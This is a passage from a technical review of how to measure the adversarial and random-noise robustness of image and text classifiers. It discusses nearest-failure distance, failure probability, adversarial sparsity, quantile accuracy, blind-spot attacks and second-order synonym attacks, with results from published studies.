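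Cao and colleagues' figures, as Sadrieh reports them, also suggest that size alone does not make a model more consistent across prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its standard deviation across prompts was also higher, at 0.156 compared with 0.133. Part of that difference may be an effect of the scoring scale, because scores near zero have little room to vary and the larger model's average was further from zero.

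These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mostly compare easy tasks with hard ones, whereas the other studies compare large models with small ones on the same tasks. A larger model can be less stable than a smaller one on problems that neither does well on, while both are stable on film reviews. The evidence that agreement rises with performance is fairly strong for short classification tasks and mild changes. The evidence that larger models are generally less stable is weak, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a clear case of the reverse. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within a point of each other, but the larger model's answers were consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller model's on only 56%.

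That case is also an argument against measuring robustness less, because the two models would have looked practically equal on average accuracy alone, despite a 22-point difference in agreement. Even on IMDb, the models changed their answer at least once on 6 to 19 of the 100 reviews.

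## How far away and how common the failures are

If a test input has 10,000 neighbours, a model that fails on one of them gets the same worst-case score for that input, zero, as a model that fails on 9,999. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. It would score 0%, like a model with no defence, and researchers would call it broken. They conclude that worst-case accuracy gives higher scores to defences that protect some inputs completely than to defences that protect every input partially.

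An evaluator can tell such models apart by measuring how far away the nearest failure is, how often a random perturbation causes one, or how much freedom an attacker needs to find one.

### Distance to the nearest failure

The distance to the nearest failure is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong:

$$r(x, y) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : f(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

The distance $r$ from a test input $x$ to the nearest failure is zero if the model already gets $x$ wrong. Worst-case accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs with $r > \varepsilon$, so knowing $r$ for every test input gives the worst-case accuracy at every radius.

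Bastani and colleagues count any change from the model's original prediction as a failure. They measure adversarial frequency, the share of inputs whose nearest failure lies within $\varepsilon$, and adversarial severity, the average distance to the nearest failure among those inputs. With $\varepsilon$ set to 20 levels, a CIFAR-10 network had a frequency of 61.5% and an average distance of 2.82 levels. Further training on adversarial images barely changed the frequency, which fell to 59.6%, but increased the average distance by more than a third, to 3.88 levels.

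Averaging over only the vulnerable inputs can also make an improved model look worse. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the same kind of training cut the frequency from 7.15% to 5.03%, but the average distance also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7 levels. Training probably fixed the digits whose failures were already far away, leaving those with closer failures in the average. If digits that aren't vulnerable are counted as 20 levels, the average over all digits rises slightly, from 19.46 to 19.58.

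These distances are estimates, because any search can miss a closer failure. On the original digit network, an older search method found failures within 20 levels for 1.32% of digits, while the new one found them for 7.15%.

The average distance also depends on which inputs are in the test set. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, point out that even a perfect classifier must have some inputs close to the boundary between two classes. A test set with many such inputs gives a low average, and removing a single image can change the minimum distance. They propose dividing each distance by a function of the model's loss on that input, so that hard inputs are not expected to have distant failures. This ratio is the same for every correctly classified input in two-class logistic regression, but the relationship between distance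 and loss is only approximate for deep networks.

A short distance does not mean that failures are common. Giraudon and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with two classes. If every input value receives independent noise, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $r$ is the $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest failure. Take a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, and let $\varepsilon = r/5.26$. The bound is then one in a million, although the noise has a typical $\ell_2$ size of $32\varepsilon$, or about six times the distance to the nearest failure. As with projected displacement, the noise is nearly at right angles to the direction that matters.

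### The probability of failure

To measure how common failures are, the evaluator chooses a probability distribution $q$ over the neighbours of $x$ and computes

$$p(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}[f(x') \neq y].$$

Drawing random neighbours and counting the errors gives an estimate of $p(x)$, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose that one neighbour in 10,000 fails and that each neighbour is equally likely to be drawn. The chance that 100 draws include a failure is $1 - 0.9999^{100}$, or about 1%. Even with 10,000 draws, the chance of finding no failures is about 37%.

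Finding no failures still gives an upper limit. If $n$ independent draws are all correct, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value for which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 draws, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. To show that the failure probability is below one in a billion, the evaluator would need about three billion draws for one image, all of them correct.

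This is less of a problem for the average over a test set. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, define a total failure probability by averaging $p(x)$ over inputs. A few inputs that fail often usually account for most of this average, so large relative errors for very robust inputs barely change it. They found that, with a large data set, one random perturbation per input often gave an accurate enough estimate.

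### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling is inadequate when the failure probability for a single input is very low. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones.

The method needs a number that shows how close the model is to an error. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The number is negative while the model is right, and a failure occurs when it reaches zero. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

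1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and compute the number for each.
2. Keep the 10% that come closest to an error, and set a threshold at the lowest value among them.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold. This makes the copies differ from one another.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set, raising the threshold each time, until it reaches zero.
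6. Multiply together the shares that passed each threshold.

If seven rounds each keep 10% and a fifth of the last set are failures, the estimate is $0.1^7 \times 0.2$, or 2 in 100 million. No round requires estimating a share smaller than a few percent.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact solvers had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 had at least one violation. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed eight of the rarest. It also took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

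The method works on larger networks too, but it is slow. For a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, testing 10,000 images one after another would take one to three and a half months.

An estimate of zero does not prove that the model has no failures. If the model never errs, the threshold never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. Splitting could also miss an isolated failure if the model classifies the surrounding inputs correctly by a wide margin, because the intermediate thresholds would not lead the samples towards it.

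In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the minimum failure probability at $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. A failure that rare would never happen by accident, but an attacker with access to the gradient might find it quickly. They accept that their measure may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary, and that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more there.

### Adversarial sparsity

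Olivier and Raj still use an attacker but restrict where it may search. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is how large the search region must be, on average, for the attacker to find a failure. A higher value suggests fewer failures.

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, they consider the corners, where every colour value has moved by the full radius, up or down. They pick a random corner $u$ and put the $n$ colour values in a random order $\sigma$. The attacker may change only the first $m$ values in that order, and the rest stay as they are in $u$. The sparsity is the average, over random choices of $u$ and $\sigma$, of the smallest $m$ that allows a failure:

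$$\text{sparsity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\sigma}\left[\min\{m : \text{a failing corner differs from } u \text{ only in } \sigma(1), \dots, \sigma(m)\}\right].$$

The estimate of $m$ comes from running a restricted version of PGD, repeatedly halving the range to find the smallest $m$ at which the attack succeeds, and averaging the results over 100 random choices. For $\ell_2$, the measure is how far the attacker must turn away from a random direction to find a failure.

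If failures are scattered at random, their number determines roughly how many free values an attacker needs to reach one. With $m$ free values, the attacker can reach $2^m$ of the $2^n$ corners. If $k$ corners fail, the attacker can expect to reach one of them when $2^m k / 2^n$ is about 1, which gives $m \approx n - \log_2 k$. Each additional free value the attacker needs therefore means half as many failures.

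Real failures may cluster, though, and the measure can then mislead. Olivier and Raj give the example of a model that fails whenever one particular value goes up, so half of all corners fail. An attacker who starts at one of those corners needs no changes, but one who starts at any other corner has to wait until that value becomes free. With 3,072 values, the attacker has to free about 768 on average, which is far above the sparsity of any real model in their tests.

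The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for a radius of 8/255. The robust models in it are named after the researchers who developed the training method.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Sparsity on vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 57 |
| Mądry's group | 47.2% | 277 |
| Rade and Moosavi | 57.5% | 209 |
| Huang's group | 57.5% | 227 |
| Huang's group, with averaged weights | 57.5% | 230 |
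| Rebuffi's group | 65.8% | 202 |

Three models have the same robust accuracy, but their sparsities range from 209 to 230. In the $\ell_2$ results, two models have nearly equal robust accuracies of 80.5% and 80.4%, but their sparsities are 0.590 and 0.545. In each case, the attacker needs more freedom to break one model than another with about the same robust accuracy.

The model from Mądry's group has the highest sparsity in the table and the lowest robust accuracy of the five robust models. This is probably the same selection effect that lowered the average distance for the digits. Olivier and Raj leave out images on which the attack finds no failure, and they suggest that better training mainly fixes images that had few failures, which would then drop out of the average. Comparisons of sparsity are therefore more reliable between models with similar robust accuracy, and more reliable still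 on the same images.

Sparsity can also distinguish between defences that all score 0% robust accuracy. Compressing images as JPEGs before classification raised an ordinary network's $\ell_\infty$ sparsity from 57 to 81, although strong attacks still succeeded on every image. The same compression slightly lowered its $\ell_2$ sparsity, from 0.180 to 0.161. Data augmentation that pastes together parts of several training images raised the $\ell_\infty$ sparsity to 105 without any adversarial training. Olivier and Raj take such gains as evidence of partial protection. But a defence that hides gradients would also raise sparsity, by making it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples, so a higher sparsity is only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it. For this reason, Olivier and Raj adapted their attack to each preprocessing defence. They still recommend robust accuracy as the main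 score for strong defences.

### When an attack indicates risk from noise

Engineers sometimes use attacks to judge whether a model is safe from accidental noise. Rossolini (2026) tested this use in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* with ordinary image classifiers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The first experiment compared random perturbations with attacks of the same size. For each image that the model classified correctly, Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random perturbations and counted the image as a failure if any of them caused an error. Far fewer images failed under random perturbations than under attack, and the two rates became comparable only for large perturbations. If none of the 700,000 draws causes an error, the 95% upper bound on the image's failure probability is about 4 in a million.

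Rossolini then measured how often perturbations near a successful attack also cause errors. The method draws random noise with mean $\kappa v$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, where $v$ is the direction of the attack, scaled to length 1. It then rescales the noise to the size of the attack. This is ordinary noise when $\kappa = 0$, and the draws concentrate around the attack as $\kappa$ grows. Rossolini calls the share of draws that cause an error the directional perturbation risk. The proposed reference level for $\kappa$ is the fourth root of the number of input values, which is about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10.

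These results are for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 network, with a radius of 8/255 and 256 random draws per image. FGSM takes a single gradient step. Rossolini's directional noisy attack averages gradients over noisy copies of the image to look for wider regions of failure.

| Attack | Success rate | Errors at $\kappa \approx 19$ | $\kappa$ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
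| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD succeeds on every image, but most of its perturbations stop working when noise moves them away from their exact direction. FGSM succeeds less often but finds wider regions of failure. The other three ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. An attack that is better at finding the worst case can therefore be less useful for predicting how a network performs under noise.

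The measure is useful for comparing how wide the regions of failure are, but even the percentages for $\kappa \approx 19$ don't estimate the risk from ordinary noise. The noise varies by only about 1 along any single direction, so a typical draw at this level lies 19 standard deviations further towards the attack than ordinary noise does. The chance of ordinary noise going that far in that direction is below $10^{-80}$. Rossolini describes this level as statistically close to uniform noise, but that description compares the shift of 19 with the total length of the noise, which is nearly 400.

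Rossolini also supports the reference level by showing that, at low values of $\kappa$, the images with the highest directional risk tend to be the ones on which ordinary noise most often causes the model to fail. This correlation weakens quickly as $\kappa$ rises. At $\kappa = 5$, the model had classified nearly all the high-risk images with low confidence, while most confidently classified images had a risk close to zero.

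A successful attack is therefore better evidence of risk from noise when the perturbation is large, when errors persist at low $\kappa$, and when the model was unsure of the original image. A successful PGD attack at a small radius on an image the model classifies confidently is weak evidence of that risk.

### Opponents and accidents

The worst case is the natural measure against an opponent who searches for failures. Such an opponent can follow gradients instead of choosing perturbations at random, so a low failure probability offers no assurance. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to use the worst case, which is that it is a property of the model and does not depend on the strength of any particular attack.

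When perturbations are accidental, choosing the network with the best worst-case accuracy can be a mistake. Wang and colleagues imagine networks that diagnose disease from medical scans, where different hospitals' equipment adds different noise. One network is right under every allowed perturbation for 80% of scans, but noise often causes errors on the rest. If it does so half the time, the network is right 90% of the time overall. A second network is fully robust on fewer scans but right on 95% of random perturbations overall, so patients are better off with it.

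Rare failures still matter if a system runs often enough. If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a service that handles 100 million inputs a day would fail on about 100 of them.

The main objection to failure probability is that it depends on the distribution $q$, and the right choice of $q$ may be unknown. If a model fails on one of ten rewordings, its failure probability is 10% when all ten are equally common and 0.1% when only one user in a thousand chooses the one that fails. Worst-case accuracy is the same in both cases.

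Even a uniform distribution favours large perturbations. In an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 image, the share of the volume within 0.49 of the centre is $0.98^{3072}$, or about $10^{-27}$, so uniform draws almost never include a small perturbation. If the evaluator chose the size uniformly first and then the direction, 98% of the draws would lie within 0.49 of the centre.

Wang and colleagues reply that $q$ need not model future noise exactly, and they report that robustness to one noise distribution carried over well to others. This is somewhat reassuring for sensor noise of uncertain strength, but independent noise in every pixel is a poor model of fog or motion blur.

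Another response is to report how the result changes with the amount of noise. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, estimate a level that a network's mean squared error stays below with 95% probability under Gaussian noise. They plot this level for standard deviations from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The reader can then pick the amount of noise that seems realistic, although the curve still assumes Gaussian noise.

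### Allowing a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a score between the average and the worst case. An input counts as correct if the model errs on at most a share $\rho$ of its random perturbations:

$$\text{quantile accuracy}(\rho) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[p(x_i) \le \rho\right].$$

With $\rho = 0$, this is nearly worst-case accuracy, except that it ignores failures that random draws have no chance of hitting.

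The choice of $\rho$ can determine which model scores higher. In the earlier ten-question example, model A fails every version of two questions and model B fails one version in five of every question. A scores 80% at any tolerance below 100%, while B scores 0% at a tolerance of 10% and 100% at a tolerance of 20%. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that $\rho$ is one more setting to justify, and that checking whether an input meets it from a finite sample requires another. For example, with 100 draws and a tolerance of 1%, an input whose true failure probability is 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

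Mu and Lim prefer a single number they call tower robustness, which is the probability that the model is right on a random neighbour of a random input. With uniform perturbations, it equals one minus the total failure probability that Wang and colleagues had defined. It can be computed without choosing a tolerance, but because it is a plain mean, A and B both score 80%.

Robey and colleagues also train networks to do well on their score. For each training image, they draw random perturbations and minimise the average loss over the share $\rho$ of them with the highest loss. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255.

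| Training | Unaltered images | After a PGD attack | Right on at least 90% of perturbations | Right on at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

The new method is clearly the best of the three against random perturbations, and it loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images. Against an attacker, it is no better than ordinary training. In this table it therefore improves only the average case, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the approach as bridging the gap between average-case and worst-case learning. Robey and colleagues did find that smaller tolerances made networks more robust to attack, but this reduced ordinary accuracy to some extent.

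Their theory helps explain the result. It considers a linear classifier for two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions. To be right on every perturbation in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the classifier must keep an input at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. To be right on all but a share $\rho$ of them, it needs only a distance $v_\rho$, set so that a share $\rho$ of the ball lies farther than $v_\rho$ from the centre in any given direction. In many dimensions, $v_\rho$ is small because nearly all of the ball lies close to the plane through its centre perpendicular to that direction. With 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 1%, $v_\rho$ is about 4% of $\varepsilon$, which is why the requirement reduces accuracy so little. Tightening the tolerance to one in a million raises it to only about 9% of $\varepsilon$. An attacker, who can use the whole radius, can still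 easily push an input that just meets this stricter standard across the boundary.

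## Failures beside the test points

Worst-case accuracy covers only the neighbourhoods of the test inputs. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs, so the score depends on 10,000 neighbourhoods, and even a proof for every one would give no guarantee for a photograph outside them. Nobody knows how to describe the full set of neighbourhoods that matter in use. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers often estimate this set with the neighbourhoods around a given test set.

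A held-out set gives a sound estimate of a model's average score on inputs from the same source, but a rare kind of input hardly affects that score. Suppose one digit in 1,000 is written on grey paper, and a model can be made to fail near every such digit. These failures lower its score by about 0.1 percentage points. If the test set contains only digits on black or white backgrounds, they don't lower the score at all.

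Researchers have looked for these failures by altering test images, by rewriting test sentences and by planting false labels in the training data.

### Digits with less contrast

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, slightly changed the contrast and brightness of test images and then attacked the altered images. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Their main MNIST network came from Mądry's group, whose adversarial training had made it robust around ordinary test digits.

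Pixel values in the study run from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white). The procedure has three steps:

1. Replace every pixel value $x$ by $x' = \alpha x + \beta$. An $\alpha$ below 1 reduces the contrast, and a positive $\beta$ makes the image lighter.
2. Check that the network's accuracy on the altered images is as high as before.
3. Attack the altered images, measuring the size of each perturbation from $x'$, not from $x$.

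Zhang and colleagues call an altered image a blind spot if people and the network both still read it correctly but a small further change makes the network fail. The altered image is therefore not itself an adversarial example.

They used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and ran it from two starting points in case the gradient was misleading at one of them. An attack succeeded if it caused an error without changing any pixel by more than 0.3, the limit used in training. Reducing the contrast makes a perturbation of 0.3 larger relative to the digit, so they also reported results for a stricter limit of $0.3\alpha$.

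| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Black pixel becomes (0 = black, 1 = white) | Accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit $0.3\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
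| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Accuracy hardly changes from row to row, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy on the altered digits would find nothing wrong. But the robust accuracy implied by the success rates is about 89% on the original digits and 0.05% on those in the last row.

In the second row, the success rate is 75.20% with the full limit and 15.20% with the stricter one. The values in the third column may explain the difference. The network was trained on images with black pixels raised to at most 0.30 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the second row, black pixels start at 0.05, so an attacker can raise them to 0.35 with the full limit and to 0.32 with the stricter one. Across all 13 results in the table, the success rate rises with this highest reachable value, from 9.70% at 0.30, through 52.30% at 0.34 and 75.20% at 0.35, to 99.95% at 0.51.

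So the network seems to have learned how light an attack on a standard digit can make the black background, and it fails soon after the attacker lightens it further. Zhang and colleagues accept that these attacks go beyond what adversarial training is meant to resist, and a defender could describe them as using a larger ball around the original test digit. But a digit scanned on slightly grey paper has no original with a black background. The scan itself is the input, and its neighbourhood is centred on it.

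Training with proofs of robustness did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained with two such methods, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Sinha's group, using $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

| Training | Data set | Accuracy, original and altered | Success on originals | Success on altered images | Success with the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group | Fashion-MNIST | 86.1%, 86.2% | 6.40% | 62.60% | 55.95% |
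| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | 97.5%, 97.4% | 2.15% | 86.35% | 80.7% |
| Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST | 79.1%, 79.2% | 6.85% | 69.95% | 65.2% |
| Sinha's group | MNIST | 98.7%, 98.4% | 12.2% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
| Sinha's group | Fashion-MNIST | 88.5%, 87.8% | 31.4% | 69.1% | 62.85% |

(The limit is 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ for the first three rows and 2 in $\ell_2$ for the others, so the rows are not directly comparable.)

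None of these results contradicts a certificate, because each altered digit needs its own proof. These methods optimise their guarantees on the training images, and the experiment shows that little of that robustness may carry over to a slightly greyer version of the same image.

### Distance from the training data

Zhang and colleagues explain blind spots as gaps in the training data. To test this, they ran images through a network and compared its internal values, $h(x)$, for each test image with those for the training images. Their measure is the average distance to the five nearest training images:

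$$D(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert h(x) - h(x_{(i)})\rVert_2.$$

On ordinary test images, attacks succeeded more often as $D$ grew. This trend held for CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and the two simpler data sets, whether or not the network that computed $h$ had been adversarially trained.

The measure works much less well for the altered images. Their distances from the training data were almost the same as those of the originals, although attacks on them succeeded far more often. An evaluator therefore can't use $D$ to detect this kind of blind spot, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, their explanation lacks direct support in the case they use to demonstrate blind spots. The altered digits may be far from the training data in some way that $D$ doesn't capture, but the black-pixel pattern explains the MNIST results more simply.

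They also estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images are already in blind spots. That figure adds little information beyond the robust accuracy, because they seem to count an image as in a blind spot whenever an attack on it succeeds.

Other work supports the more general finding that robustness depends on the inputs where it is measured. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that, on variants of MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models are sensitive to meaning-preserving changes to the data. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust models on inputs that differed from the models' training data. For CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, changing the contrast lowered robust accuracy by 32 points on average, and fog lowered it by 30.

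Some of that loss would occur without any attack, because heavy corruption makes images harder to classify. The model with the highest robust accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 70.76% on those images to 44.49% on the changed data, which included newly collected images as well as corruptions. Its accuracy without an attack also fell, from 93.25% to 76.04%. These figures imply that attacks succeeded on about 24% of the ordinary images it classified correctly and about 41% of the changed ones, so the model did become easier to attack.

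Li and colleagues also found that, averaged over 15 types of corruption, robust accuracy on corrupted images rose almost linearly with robust accuracy on the originals, which explained 98% of the variation. The relationship was weaker for contrast, fog and noise, and individual models could fall far from the line. For example, one model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, when the average loss was 9. An evaluator can therefore use robust accuracy on the original images to predict roughly how a typical model will do on corrupted ones, but should still test any model that matters.

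### Sentences near a test sentence

*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the blind-spot study, uses a language model to rewrite a test sentence and then swaps one word in the result for a synonym. The paper defines a model as first-order robust on a sentence if synonym swaps do not change its prediction. Second-order robustness also requires that a swap in the nearby rewritten sentences does not change the prediction.

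Their task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, using the data set SST-2. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a word in the test sentence and a synonym for it from a fixed list. Of the available pairs, take the one whose two words, given to the model alone, get the most different predictions.
2. Hide each word of the sentence in turn and ask the language model DistilBERT for likely replacements. Keep up to 20 for each position, and drop any that DistilBERT considers much less likely than its first choice.
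3. Build a new sentence from each replacement. Repeat the process on the new sentences to change more words.
4. In every sentence built this way, swap the chosen word for its synonym and compare the model's two predictions.
5. Count the test sentence as a failure if the predictions differ for any sentence.

For example, a robustly trained model classified the test phrase "a tender, heartfelt family drama" as positive, even when "deepest" replaced "heartfelt". The search changed the phrase to "a somber, heartfelt funeral drama", which the model also classified as positive, with 60% probability. Replacing "heartfelt" with "deepest" in that version changed the prediction to negative, with 61% probability.

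The rewritten sentence can differ greatly in meaning from the original, as it does here, because the two predictions being compared are both for the rewritten sentence, one with the swap and one without. Nobody has to label the rewritten sentence, because if the swap keeps the sentiment, both versions have the same correct answer, and a model that gives different answers must be wrong on one of them.

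Write $M(x)$ for the sentences that DistilBERT can produce from $x$, including $x$ itself, and $\tilde{x} \oplus p$ for the sentence $\tilde{x}$ after the synonym swap $p$. The second-order success rate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\tilde{x} \in M(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\left[f(\tilde{x} \oplus p) \neq f(\tilde{x})\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of the search on the 872 sentences of the SST-2 dev set. The smaller one tries every combination of up to two replacements. The larger one allows up to six, which makes too many combinations to try, so in each round it keeps the 20 sentences that come closest to getting opposite predictions before and after the swap. It stops as soon as it finds a failure.

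For comparison, they ran two attacks that start from the test sentence itself. The Genetic attack uses an evolutionary search to combine synonym swaps. BAE uses a language model to generate replacements, which need not be on the synonym list.

| Model | Genetic | BAE | Up to two replacements | Up to six replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network (CNN) | 62.0% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
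| BERT-base, ordinary | 41.0% | 61.5% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Robust bag-of-words model | 28.0% | 63.1% | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| Robust CNN | 23.0% | 64.4% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| Robust LSTM | 24.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Robust Transformer | 56.0% | 71.6% | 91.2% | 96.2% |

Robust training reduced the Genetic attack's success on the CNN from 62.0% to 23.0%, but the larger second-order search still found a nearby failure for 96.0% of the sentences. The models had been trained to resist swaps from the same synonym list that the second-order search uses. That training seems to help mostly on sentences like those in the data set.

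The Genetic figures come from only 100 sentences because the attack is slow. Given sampling error alone, the true rate for the robust CNN could be from about 16% to 32%, still far below 96.0%. BAE's rates are less useful as a baseline. In one published example, BAE changed a "bad" high school production to a "great" one, and the changed prediction was counted as a success even though the edit had reversed the meaning and the prediction should have changed.

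### Searching more sentences finds more failures

The gap between 23.0% and 96.0% overstates the difference between test sentences and their neighbours, because the first figure comes from attacking one sentence and the second from looking through many sentences until one fails.

A sentence of 20 words, with 20 candidate replacements for each word, has up to 400 variants with one word replaced, 76,000 with two and about 2.5 trillion with six. If a model failed on one variant in 125, independently of the others, a search through the 400 one-word variants would find a failure about 96% of the time. A model could therefore be stable on more than 99% of the nearby sentences and still fail this test almost every time.

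Two other results help to judge how common the failures are. On the robust CNN, the larger search changed only 1.3 words on average, so it rarely needed anything close to the six replacements it was allowed. The smaller search had already succeeded for 91.0% of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing up to six words at random, without guidance from the model's probabilities, and found a vulnerable sentence for 22.3%. Their description of this baseline doesn't specify how many rewritten sentences each attempt produced. If each produced only one, roughly a fifth of random rewrites were vulnerable, which would be a serious weakness, but the share could be much lower if each produced many.

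An evaluator who wants to know whether robustness carries over to new sentences should report the share of sentences near the test set that are vulnerable to a single swap, and could compare it with the share of test sentences vulnerable to the same swap. Adding more rewritten sentences would make the estimate more precise without pushing it upwards.

### Whether the swap keeps the sentiment

Some of the failures come from poor word swaps rather than from the model. The published examples include "fans" for "stalkers", "back" for "backwards" and "hard" for "laborious", which are poor synonyms in their sentences. A search for changed predictions will tend to find swaps that change the meaning.

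Zhang and colleagues had annotators check 100 successful attacks by judging the sentiment of the original and rewritten sentences, each with and without the swap. The swap kept the sentiment in 85% of the originals but only 71% of the rewritten sentences. The annotators rated the rewritten sentences slightly less natural, at 3.63 on a five-point scale compared with 3.87 for the originals.

If the 71% applies to the robust CNN, about 68% of the test sentences have a vulnerable neighbour that also passes the human check. This figure is rough. The 100 attacks may not represent that model. A swap counted as keeping the sentiment only if people judged both versions positive or both negative, so pairs they found neutral counted as failures. And when a swap fails the check, the same test sentence may have another vulnerable neighbour that would pass. Even so, much of the gap remains after correcting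 for bad swaps.

The model's confidence in the two conflicting predictions may matter more. If a model's probability of "positive" moves by only two points when "enjoyable" replaces "fun", the predicted label stays the same on most sentences. But the search can rewrite a sentence until the probability is so close to 50% that two points change the label. The published failures of the robust CNN look like this, since in all 14 examples the predicted class has a probability between 52% and 66% both before and after the swap.

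The 14 examples for an LSTM without robust training include much worse failures. It called "the movie is just a pretty old monster" negative with a probability of 94%. With "longtime" in place of "old", it was 94% sure that the sentence was positive. In five of the 14 examples, the model gave opposite answers with probabilities above 80%. These are illustrations chosen for a paper, so they don't establish how often either kind of failure occurs. But they suggest that robust training helped in a way that the success rates of 99.5% for the ordinary LSTM and 96.0% for the robust CNN conceal. (The two models also differ in architecture, so training may not explain all of the contrast.)

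### Robustness over the whole input space

One could try to avoid the choice of test points altogether, by requiring the model to give the same answer on every pair of nearby inputs:

$$\lVert x - y\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(y) \qquad \text{for all inputs } x, y.$$

This property is called global robustness. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that no useful classifier can have it in this form, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. In CIFAR-10, for example, changing every colour value by up to 8 levels at a time can turn any picture into any other in at most 32 steps. If no step may change the label, every picture must get the same label, whether it shows a cat or a lorry.

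Athavale and colleagues therefore apply the requirement only where the classifier is confident. In an earlier version of the property, no input classified with confidence above a threshold $\tau$ may have a neighbour in another class. Their new version forbids only pairs of neighbours that get different labels, both with confidence above $\tau$. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and a small change to the picture makes it a cat with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the earlier version but not the new one. The new version allows it because a user could send every answer with confidence below 80% to a person for checking.

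On film reviews, an 80% confidence threshold would exclude all 14 published failures of the robust CNN from the count, but not the LSTM's five confident reversals. That distinction seems reasonable for a system that refers uncertain cases to a person, but it is little help where the system has to act on every answer.

A network could also satisfy the new property by confidently labelling every picture a cat, or by never exceeding 80% confidence. An evaluator would therefore need to report accuracy and the share of confident answers as well.

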